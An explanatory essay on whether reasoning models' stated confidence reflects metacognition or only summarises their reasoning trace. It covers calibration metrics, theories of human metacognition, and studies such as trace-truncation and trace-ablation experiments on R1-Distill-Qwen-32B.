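# Whether Calibrated Confidence in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is Metacognition or a Product of the Reasoning Trace

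## Stated confidence and how it is scored

Large language models can state how confident they are in their answers. For example, a model may reason through a trivia question for a few paragraphs, give an answer and add that it is 80% sure. One answer isn't enough to test that figure, but over many questions we can count how many of the answers marked 80% are right. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran this check on trivia questions in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, using R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning at length. At stated confidence levels above 60%, the model's accuracy was close to its stated confidence.

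The cause of such a match between stated confidence and accuracy is an open question. The model might assess its own state, or it might summarise the text it has just written, using cues available to any competent reader. It might also respond to how hard the question is for language models in general, or repeat a habit that training rewarded. Any of these could yield "80%" on answers that are right about 80% of the time, so the match alone doesn't show which one is responsible. The difference matters to users because, if the figure only summarises the text, a wrong answer with a fluent and orderly argument will carry high confidence, and they will get no warning. Moore (2026) writes in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that bad calibration may lead users to trust faulty outputs or doubt accurate ones.

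### How a model produces an answer and a confidence

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), the probability that this token comes next. A program selects one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The program may always take the most probable token, which practitioners call greedy decoding, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and an output of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the probability of the whole output is

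$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so if a model writes intermediate steps before it answers, the answer depends on those steps. The steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Many models write one when the prompt asks for it. Reasoning models are trained to write long traces by default; OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. According to Yoon and colleagues, reasoning models use these traces to try alternatives, check answers and backtrack, and they often write phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", which are rare in the output of ordinary instruction-tuned models.

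One trace they print is about which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The text begins with Solon but rules him out because his council had 400 members. It then turns to Cleisthenes, noting that local districts sent representatives to his council. Finally, it rejects Pericles as too late and ends by describing the model as "pretty confident". A reader who knows no Greek history could guess from this text that the answer is probably right.

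A model generates a stated confidence such as "80%" the same way it generates any other text, by predicting tokens from the question, the trace and the answer that precede them. It has no separate channel for self-assessment and no record of which tokens it wrote. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that the models in its set-up cannot distinguish their own tokens from those a third party supplied. The writer of a trace therefore differs from another model that reads it only in its weights, the numerical parameters set by training, and in the internal activity those weights produce as the model processes the text. Any special knowledge a model has of its own reliability must come from these weights and this activity.

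### Ways of asking

Most papers call stated confidence "verbalized confidence", and researchers elicit it in several formats. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked for only a guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. In another version, they had the model choose from a list of phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and converted each phrase into a probability using a survey of 123 people. Yoon and colleagues combined phrases and probabilities in ten classes, such as "Highly likely" for 0.8–0.9 and "Almost certain" for 0.9–1.0. Their prompt has the model work through the question, assess its confidence by looking back over its thinking, and then pick a class. The format can affect calibration. When they asked R1-Distill-Qwen-32B for a number instead of a class, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on trivia rose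 from 0.04 to 0.18, although it answered almost as many questions correctly.

A model can state its confidence before it answers, in the same response as the answer, or in a second turn. For the first case, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability that they would answer a given question correctly, which they call P(IK), for "I know". At that point the model has no reasoning trace to draw on, whereas after answering it can use the whole trace.

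Two other quantities are also called confidence, and either can differ from the confidence the model states in writing. The first, token probability, is the probability the network assigned to the words of its answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, object that this measures uncertainty about wording. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even though the model makes the same claim in nearly every case. Token probability is also hard to interpret in a reasoning model, because once a trace has concluded that the reformer was Cleisthenes, the token "Cleisthenes" will usually be very probable, whether or not the conclusion is sound. The second quantity, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), avoids the paraphrase problem. Researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and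 measure the probability of the token "True".

Measuring confidence by agreement across samples requires no access to the model's probabilities. The researcher asks the model the same question several times and uses the share of runs that give the most common answer as the confidence score. Tian and colleagues used ten runs per question, which takes about ten times as much computation as asking once.

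A model's stated confidence can be uninformative even when its token probabilities help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, when the prompt only asks for a percentage. The entropy of the same models' token probabilities, which measures how widely probability is spread over the alternatives, separates correct from incorrect answers substantially better.

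### Three scores

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, the answers to which it assigns confidence $p$ are correct with probability $p$:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence}=p)=p$$

With a finite number of answers nobody can check this at every value, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare averages within each bin. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) credits to Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht in 2015:

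$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ the total number of answers, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the share of correct answers in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ the mean confidence in it. An ECE of zero is perfect, and 0.15 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 15 percentage points on average. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original definition left the binning ambiguous. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while others divide the confidence scale at fixed points. ECEs from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

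AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(p^{+}>p^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+}=p^{-})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged, even if the new values are badly calibrated.

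The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-c_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a model that always gives 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards truthful reporting. Suppose an answer has a probability $q$ of being correct and the model states $p$. The expected score is

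$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

and this is smallest when $p=q$. The term $(p-q)^2$ penalises miscalibration. The term $q(1-q)$ remains even when calibration is perfect, and a model can lower its average only by sorting its answers into groups that are mostly right and groups that are mostly wrong. ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a calibrated-random baseline.

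### Two models with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical models, Flat and Split, each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Flat writes "70%" after every answer. Split writes "95%" after 50 answers, 45 of them correct, and "75%" after the other 50, 25 of them correct.

Flat has a single bin, with confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.70, so its ECE is 0. Every comparison between a correct and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$.

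Split is overconfident by 5 points in the upper bin and 25 in the lower, which gives an ECE of $0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.25=0.15$. The AUROC compares each correct answer with each wrong one, which makes $70\times30=2{,}100$ pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in $45\times25=1{,}125$ pairs, and the two tie in $45\times5+25\times25=850$. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of $(1{,}125+425)/2{,}100$, or about 0.74. The Brier score is about 0.20.

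| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Split | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Split, with 95% changed to 90% and 75% to 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

Flat has perfect ECE, but its confidence contains no information about which 30 answers are wrong. It could get this score with no information beyond its average accuracy. In the limiting case, which Tian and colleagues give in a footnote, a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% has perfect ECE. Split's confidence figures are too high, but a user who wants to recheck half of the answers could use them to choose which half, and would find 25 of the 30 errors there. As the bottom row of the table shows, someone with a set of marked answers could correct Split's figures by relabelling two values. Relabelling Flat's one value would not help identify its wrong answers.

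Psychologists who study metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, have long distinguished sensitivity (how well confidence separates correct from incorrect responses) from calibration. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) also lists them as different measures.

Split's AUROC still does not show where its confidence comes from. Suppose the 50 answers marked 95% were to short sums and the 50 marked 75% were to long ones. A rule based only on the length of the sum would produce every number in Split's row of the table, without using the answers or any information from inside the model.

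### The first experiments, 2022 and 2023

Lin and colleagues ran into this problem in what they believed was the first demonstration of a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so a correct answer to an easy question could get a low label if GPT-3 usually got that type wrong. They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, its numerical confidence had a calibration error of 16 points, compared with 31 for a baseline that always gave the same confidence. On multiplication and division, the baseline had a lower calibration error than the model, 9 points compared with 19, and about the same squared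 error. To check whether GPT-3 had only learned crude signs of difficulty, they fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operator and the number format. It did worse than GPT-3 on both test sets, though only slightly worse in squared error on one of them.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic worked mostly with models that had not yet been trained on human preferences. Their P(IK) results show that a model can discriminate well without being well calibrated. A 52-billion-parameter model that learned P(IK) on trivia alone reached an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic, but its Brier score was 0.19. Adding arithmetic to the training tasks improved the Brier score to 0.04 and the AUROC to 0.99. The model's ranking of questions had therefore transferred from trivia far better than its probability estimates had. Kadavath and colleagues also concede that a model trained this way might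 be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it knows the answer itself.

Both teams relied on fine-tuning for these results. Tian and colleagues instead asked chat models already in public use (ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2) to state their confidence. Developers had tuned these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tends to worsen the calibration of token probabilities. For ChatGPT on trivia, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07, half that of agreement across ten samples. On science questions, however, Claude 1 did worse with a single stated number than with sample agreement. The prompt also made a large difference. ChatGPT's ECE on those science questions dropped from 0.23 to 0.07 when it had to list four guesses with a probability for each.

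They also had ChatGPT explain its thinking step by step first, but this did not noticeably improve calibration on any of the three datasets. Two years later, Yoon and colleagues got a different result with models trained to reason at length.

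## What would count as metacognition

Whether a reasoning model's calibrated confidence counts as metacognition depends partly on how the word is defined, and language model researchers have not agreed on a definition. Liu and colleagues found in their survey that many papers use the word for any model that reflects on and revises its output, while others mean something narrower, such as a model's evaluation of its own competence from its internal representations. Psychologists use the word in an older, stricter sense.

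### Monitoring and control

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide thinking into two levels. The object level does the task, such as memorising word pairs, and the meta-level holds a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring updates that model with information from the object level, while control sends information back down to start, continue or stop an activity. *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) gives the example of a student preparing for an exam, who reads and memorises the material while tracking progress and changing course as needed.

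Monitoring does not have to be accurate in this scheme. Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect measuring devices of their own minds, and introspective reports as data that a theory has to explain. In a 1988 experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but then recalled only 49%. In Nelson and Narens's first experiment, in 1976, people judged how likely they were to recognise number–word pairs later. Their judgments were very consistent on a retest but barely predicted recognition. A language model could therefore be monitoring something even if its confidence is badly calibrated, though consistent confidence does not guarantee that it is monitoring anything useful.

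A confidence figure at the end of a response is monitoring at most, because it comes too late to change the response. Nelson and Narens describe a similar "spylike" mechanism, which has information about a system but no influence on it. Backtracking inside a trace, as when the text about the council of 500 drops Solon, looks more like control. But to establish control, an experimenter would have to show that the model changed direction because of some estimate of its own reliability, and not just because Solon's council was a different size.

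### First-order and second-order confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, ask which internal state a confidence judgment draws on. Take a person who has to say whether a pattern on a screen is moving left or right. The true direction $d$ is −1 for left and 1 for right, and the person receives a noisy internal sample $X_{act}$ centred on $d$. A positive sample leads to the answer "right", a negative one to "left". In a first-order model, the same sample also fixes the confidence. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and both directions are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

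$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid X_{act})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2|X_{act}|/\sigma^2}}$$

With $\sigma=1$, a sample of 0.05 gives a confidence of 52% and a sample of 1.5 gives 95%. Confidence never drops below 50%, because evidence against the chosen answer would have produced the other answer. A first-order system can therefore have low confidence in an answer it has just given, but it cannot rate that answer as probably wrong.

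People do notice such mistakes, often very quickly. Fleming and Daw explain this with a second-order model, where confidence draws on a separate sample, $X_{conf}$, whose noise has correlation $\rho$ with the noise in $X_{act}$. The system combines $X_{conf}$ with its own observed answer to infer how likely that answer is to be correct. When $X_{conf}$ points firmly to the right after the answer "left", confidence falls below 50%. If the two samples are equally noisy and $\rho$ rises to 1, they become identical and the model is first-order again. Fleming and Daw also describe a postdecisional model, in which evidence that arrives after the choice can reveal an error.

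In the second-order model, a person's own answer is evidence about the mental processing that produced it, so confidence ratings made after answering should separate right from wrong answers better than ratings made beforehand. Fleming and Daw found this pattern in published data on anagrams. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two later experiments in which metacognition was also more efficient when people had information about their own response.

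*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies the distinction to language models. On a first-order account, stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer. On a second-order account, it includes other information about the answer's quality, which would let a model recognise an error after committing to it. The 50% floor applies only to tasks with two options. First-order confidence can fall to 25% with four options, and much lower on an open question, so a stated 40% on a trivia answer isn't evidence of error detection. Better evidence would be the model rating another answer above its own. Even this can mislead, because random sampling can produce an answer that the network scored below another one, and first-order confidence would then be enough to reveal the error.

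If a system's confidence rises on correct answers and falls on errors as a task gets easier, that pattern can't settle which kind of confidence the system has. Fleming and Daw's simulations produced it in first-order, postdecisional and second-order models alike. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, had models judge contrast, size or shape in simple images. They measured the gap between the two possible answers' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. In Qwen 2.5 7B, as the images became easier, the gap grew on correct answers and shrank on errors. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the logits in these tasks reflect a graded internal variable for the evidence. The experiment did not measure confidence that the model put into words.

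### Confidence from cues

One of the leading theories of human metacognition is that people judge their own memory by reading cues, although sceptics often treat cue reading as an alternative to genuine metacognition. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argues that people cannot directly observe how strong their memories are and infer it from cues. Intrinsic cues are properties of the material, such as how closely two words are related. Extrinsic cues are conditions of study, such as the number of repetitions. Mnemonic cues come from the person's own processing, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. In four experiments, item difficulty affected people's predictions of recall about as much as it affected recall itself, but repetition and presentation time affected the predictions less than the recall. Koriat studied predictions made during learning, so the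 theory has to be extended somewhat to cover confidence in an answer already given.

Effort, for example, is a cue that needs interpretation. According to *Knowing by Doing* (2015), people's metacognitive judgments fall with effort when the item demands it, and rise with effort when people choose to invest it to reach a goal. A long reasoning trace is similarly ambiguous, since it may be long because the question was hard or because someone asked the model to be thorough.

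On Koriat's theory, then, a model that based its confidence on cues would be doing what people do, so its use of cues would not count against metacognition. On Fleming and Daw's theory, a model that assessed its trace exactly as it would assess a stranger's could also qualify. They introduce the second-order computation with two people, one who acts and one who rates the actor's answers, and argue that rating oneself is computationally equivalent.

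The remaining contrast is in who can observe the cues. Anyone can see how closely two words are related or count the repetitions, but only the learner notices how easily the answer came. Liu and colleagues describe a stricter notion, introspection, as knowledge that comes from internal states and is inaccessible to outside observers. A reasoning model's trace shows much of what would be private in a person, including the false starts, the rejected candidates and the length of the search. A model that relied on these cues would meet Koriat's conditions for metacognition but would not be introspecting in Liu and colleagues' sense.

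### What token order guarantees

A model samples its stated confidence $c$, like any other text, from a distribution $p(c\mid x,r,a)$, where $x$ is the question, $r$ the trace and $a$ the answer. Confidence would depend on the trace whether the model checked every step or followed a crude rule, such as writing "90%" whenever the trace contains no "maybe". Traces that go wrong also tend to produce wrong answers. If those traces contain more hedging than others, the crude rule will produce a correlation between confidence and accuracy without any monitoring.

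A change in confidence when an experimenter edits the trace isn't very informative, because some dependence on the trace is built in. An edit becomes informative when it separates two cues, for example by breaking the logic of an argument without changing its tone.

A person who has written out an argument may remember doubts that never reached the page. A standard transformer, the network design behind most language models, keeps no such separate record, because the same weights and the same text produce the same internal activations, apart from small rounding differences in hardware. A fresh copy of the model given the trace would therefore compute the same activations that the original carried forward from it. Kumaran and colleagues had to plan their experiments around this. Neuroscientists can show an animal the same image repeatedly and use the variation in its internal response, but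 a deterministic model gives identical logits every time, so Kumaran and colleagues varied irrelevant details of the images instead.

The model may still have a signal of its own. Suppose that "Solon" was nearly as probable as "Cleisthenes" when the model named its answer. The text doesn't record this near-tie, but the same weights can recover it from the text, while a model with different weights would compute different probabilities. Let $W$ be the weights of the model that wrote the text (the author) and $V$ the weights of a model that reads it. The author's confidence is a function $f_W(x,r,a)$, and the reader's estimate is a function $g_V(x,r,a)$ of the same text. We can test whether $f_W$ tracks the correctness of the author's answers better than $g_V$ does when the two models are equally capable.

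The reader should be as capable as the author, because a weaker reader can do badly by failing to follow the argument, and a stronger one can do well by solving the problem itself. The author's confidence must also improve a forecast based on the reader's estimate by more than another outside reader's would, since a second opinion often improves a forecast. The comparison also assumes that both models see the trace. If a program deletes the trace before asking the author for its confidence, the author has less information than the reader.

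### Three accounts and their predictions

According to the shared-difficulty account, stated confidence reflects how hard a question is for language models in general. We can test this by asking a model the same question repeatedly. Suppose it answers 20 times and is right 12 times. If the account is correct, the model's average confidence should be no higher on those 12 attempts than on the other 8, because the question was equally hard each time.

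The trace-reading account allows confidence to differ between attempts because their traces differ. On this account, confidence summarises cues that any competent reader could use. An equally capable model given the question, trace and answer should therefore separate right attempts from wrong ones as well as the model that wrote the trace. The internal-signal account predicts that the reader model will do worse, because the writer model's weights recover something from the text that the reader's do not. Tests of privileged access directly compare the two models.

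Shared difficulty and trace-reading can both contribute to calibrated confidence. A hard question tends to leave false starts and hedges in a trace, and a reader can infer the difficulty from them. Shared difficulty is also compatible with the internal-signal account, because a probe might find difficulty encoded in the model's activations, and other models might encode it too. The trace-reading and internal-signal accounts disagree about whether a model's confidence contains information about its accuracy that an equally capable reader could not get from the trace. Only one can be right about this for a given model and task, but the answer may vary between models, and a single confidence figure may combine cues in the trace with signals available only to the model. Trained habit is compatible with all three accounts, since training could teach a model to respond to difficulty, to wording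 or to some signal of its own.

The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues suggest that one could also test shared difficulty by holding difficulty constant. In their contrast task, stimulus strength predicted Qwen's correct answers with an AUROC of 0.864. The logit gap alone reached 0.907, and the two together reached 0.926. Among images of equal strength, Qwen was still more likely to answer correctly when the gap was larger, so the gap reflected more than the difficulty the experimenters had set. But images of equal strength differed in their random noise, and some may have been harder for every model. Ruling that out would require measuring difficulty by how other models perform on the same images.

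### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

AUROC depends on task performance as well as metacognition. A model that finds a task easy has more information to base its confidence on, so its confidence usually separates right from wrong answers better, even if the model is no better at judging itself. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory.

The calculation starts from a task with two kinds of stimulus, S1 and S2, for instance negative and positive sentences. Signal detection theory assumes that each sentence produces an internal amount of evidence. Over many sentences these amounts form two bell curves, one for each kind, with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between their means is d′, the sensitivity. The model answers "S2" when the evidence exceeds a criterion and "S1" otherwise. Researchers can't see the curves, but they can recover the distance from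 the answers:

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of S2 sentences that the model labels S2, and the false-alarm rate is the share of S1 sentences that it labels S2. The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations. If a model labels 84% of each kind correctly, the rates are 0.84 and 0.16, their $z$ values are about 1 and −1, and d′ is about 2.

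The next step is to calculate how well confidence could separate correct answers from wrong ones, given that sensitivity. An ideal rater bases confidence on the distance between the evidence and the criterion. In one example, d′ is 2, the criterion is halfway between the curves, and the rater reports high confidence when the evidence is at least one standard deviation from the criterion. It then gives high confidence to 59% of correct answers and 14% of wrong ones.

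Suppose the real model gives high confidence to 59% of its correct answers but to 24% of its wrong ones. An ideal rater would produce those two figures if its d′ were only about 1.5. That value is the model's meta-d′, the sensitivity implied by its confidence ratings. The M-ratio, which researchers read as metacognitive efficiency, is

$$M_{ratio}=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

and here it equals 0.75. At 1, the confidence uses all the information behind the choice, and below 1 some of it is lost. Values above 1 occur in people too. Fleming and Daw attribute them to information that reaches the confidence judgment and not the choice, the same condition that makes error detection possible.

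### The 2026 measurements

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this method to GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with its reasoning mode off, and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each response also included a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The sentiment task had 20,000 sentences, and the other two had 10,000 each.

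| Task | Measure | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | M-ratio | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | M-ratio | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| | AUROC | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | M-ratio | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | AUROC | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1 by more than chance would explain. Correcting for sensitivity changes the comparisons between tasks and models. GPT-5's AUROC ranges from 0.73 to 0.87 across the tasks, but its M-ratio hardly changes. DeepSeek has a higher AUROC on sentiment (0.80) than Mistral has on speech or writing (0.67), but a lower M-ratio. However, these are short classification tasks and only GPT-5 ran in a reasoning mode, so the figures are weak evidence about confidence after a long trace.

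Servajean and Servajean also tested a form of control by stating in the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. GPT-5 then required more evidence for the risky answer. On the missing "the", its criterion moved between −1.43 and 0.77 standard deviations depending on which answer was risky. The other two models' criteria shifted less, and in some conditions not measurably. Such a shift shows that a model can trade one kind of error for another when prompted, but not that it used the confidence it would have stated to do so.

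Other M-ratios published in 2026 are much less reliable. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct twice on the same 3,000 trivia questions, once with 16-bit weights and once with weights compressed to roughly five bits. The M-ratio for arts and literature was the lowest of four subjects in the compressed version (0.61) and the highest in the 16-bit version (1.54). The ranking of the subjects by AUROC did not change. Most of the d′ values were well below 1, and dividing by such a small number to get the M-ratio magnifies any error.

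There is a more basic problem, which the same author sets out in a paper revised in July. An open trivia question has no S1 and S2. To apply the formula at all, a researcher has to treat "correct" and "wrong" as the two stimuli and the confidence levels as the response. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness by confidence, and their ratio stays near 1 by construction. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, therefore drops the M-ratios of an earlier version and instead reports the share of uncertainty about correctness that the confidence removes:

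$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of correctness and $I$ is the mutual information between correctness and confidence. On trivia questions the share was 0.30 for Llama-3-8B-Base, 0.26 for its instruction-tuned version, 0.21 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.15 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Confidence here was average token probability, so these results do not cover stated confidence either. The revision also corrected a scoring program that had missed 53% of one model's right answers, which moved Mistral from first place to third.

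Even in a proper two-choice task, an M-ratio measures how much information the confidence carries but doesn't show where the confidence came from. The calculation uses only the stimuli, the answers and the ratings, so meta-d′ would be the same if a reader model supplied the same ratings after reading the trace. Servajean and Servajean therefore make no claim about whether the models they tested monitor themselves.

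A rater can get a high M-ratio from difficulty alone, just as a rule based on the length of the sums could produce Split's AUROC. Suppose half the sentences in a two-choice task are easy, with 95% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 60% correct. The rater gives high confidence to every easy sentence and low confidence to every hard one. Overall accuracy is 77.5%, and if the model does equally well on S1 and S2, its d′ is 1.5. High confidence goes to 61% of the correct answers and 11% of the wrong ones. An ideal rater would need a d′ of about 2.3 to match that, so the M-ratio is about 1.5. The confidence here reflects only the difficulty of the sentence, although the usual reading of such a ratio is that confidence contains information the choice lacked. Real sentences also vary in difficulty, which may explain some of the efficiency measured in GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral.

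## How reasoning first changes stated confidence

Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that models with long reasoning traces usually state their confidence more accurately than similar models without them. They then changed the traces to test whether stated confidence depends on them.

### Six reasoning models and their counterparts

The study compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. It compared R1-Distill-Qwen, QwQ and OR1-Preview with Qwen2.5-Instruct, GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5-Instruct. Qwen3 served as its own counterpart because users can switch its long reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

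Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two collections of hard multiple-choice questions. Every model got the prompt with ten confidence classes. Because R1-Distill, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely followed its instruction to reason about their confidence, the researchers added a sentence to their traces to start that reasoning.

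Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings (six models on six datasets). The exceptions they list are all in AUROC on multiple-choice questions, but their full tables show another on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where R1-Distill had a worse ECE (0.105) than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.094). The preprint's main tables also give identical figures, to the third decimal, for QwQ and for Qwen3 with reasoning on across all six datasets, which is almost certainly a copying error. If we count those two as one model, 30 settings remain, and the reasoning model did better on every measure in 26. Qwen3 probably does benefit from reasoning. Its figures are distinct from QwQ's in a separate test, where models gave only a phrase without a probability range, and its ECE on TriviaQA there was 0.079 with reasoning and 0.169 without.

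The recall questions are the most informative because reasoning hardly changes accuracy on them. When an overconfident model gets more answers right, its ECE falls even if its confidence stays the same, so a lower ECE on mathematics may only mean that the model got better at mathematics. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill answered 72.7% of questions correctly and Qwen2.5-Instruct 71.8%, but R1-Distill's ECE was 0.042 and Qwen2.5-Instruct's was 0.129. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the two highest confidence classes, while R1-Distill spread its answers more widely, though it rarely went below 55%.

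For R1-Distill, the improvement is mainly in the level of confidence. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.782, compared with 0.769 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, a difference smaller than the variation of about 0.02 between resampled sets of questions. When R1-Distill used random sampling, as its developers recommend, its AUROC dropped to 0.767. GLM-Z1's advantage over GLM-4 on the same questions was much larger, 0.777 compared with 0.675.

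### Confidence at each tenth of the trace

If the trace itself improves confidence, the improvement should grow as the trace gets longer. Yoon and colleagues tested this by cutting finished traces at every 10% of their tokens, from 0% to 100%. After each cut, they added the marker that ends the model's reasoning, followed by "Answer:", which forced the model to answer and state a confidence from the text so far. They used only the recall datasets, where stopping early reduces accuracy only a little.

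On TriviaQA, R1-Distill's AUROC rose by about 0.008 per step. Over ten steps that adds up to 0.08, most of the difference between its AUROC with no trace (0.689) and with the full trace (0.782). The other reasoning models mostly improved too, although Qwen3's ECE showed no reliable trend. The instruction-tuned models did not improve steadily, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

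The trace about the council of 500 shows confidence changing within a single question. R1-Distill's answer was "Cleisthenes" at every cut, including the one before the first word of reasoning. Its confidence rose when the model wrote that Cleisthenes created the council, fell when it brought up Pericles, and rose again once it had rejected him. The question was equally hard throughout, so its difficulty alone cannot explain these changes. But a trace may reveal difficulty gradually, in which case a model that was only estimating difficulty would also become better calibrated as it read more of the trace.

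Yoon and colleagues did not give the partial traces to another model, which might have produced the same rises and falls in confidence. The experiment therefore can't show whether the confidence came from a private evaluation or from ordinary reading of the trace.

### Removing parts of the trace

In a further experiment, they took R1-Distill's finished traces, removed one component at a time and asked the model again for its answer and confidence. To remove the explicit reasoning about confidence, they cut the trace just before the sentence that had prompted it. For the other components, they had GPT-4.1 edit the text. In one version, it removed the hedging words and kept the rest as close to the original as possible. In another, it kept only the passages that supported the final answer, which removed the alternatives and the backtracking.

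| Trace shown to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.782 | 0.042 | 0.749 | 0.195 |
| Without explicit reasoning about confidence | 0.763 | 0.063 | 0.718 | 0.187 |
| Without hedging words | 0.837 | 0.109 | 0.784 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.734 | 0.161 | 0.728 | 0.341 |
| No trace | 0.689 | 0.150 | 0.618 | 0.359 |

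Explicit reasoning about confidence made only a small difference. This is some evidence against the view that a model's self-assessment happens in the sentences that express it.

GPT-4.1 worked from traces that already lacked this explicit reasoning, so we should compare its two edited versions with the second row of the table. On that comparison, removing alternatives and backtracking raises ECE sharply, from 0.063 to 0.161 on TriviaQA and from 0.187 to 0.341 on NonambigQA. AUROC changes little, falling by 0.029 on TriviaQA and rising by 0.010 on NonambigQA. Yoon and colleagues compare with the original trace instead, and conclude that the model also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the closer comparison, the alternatives mainly keep confidence down. R1-Distill was about as badly calibrated when given a one-sided argument as when given no argument.

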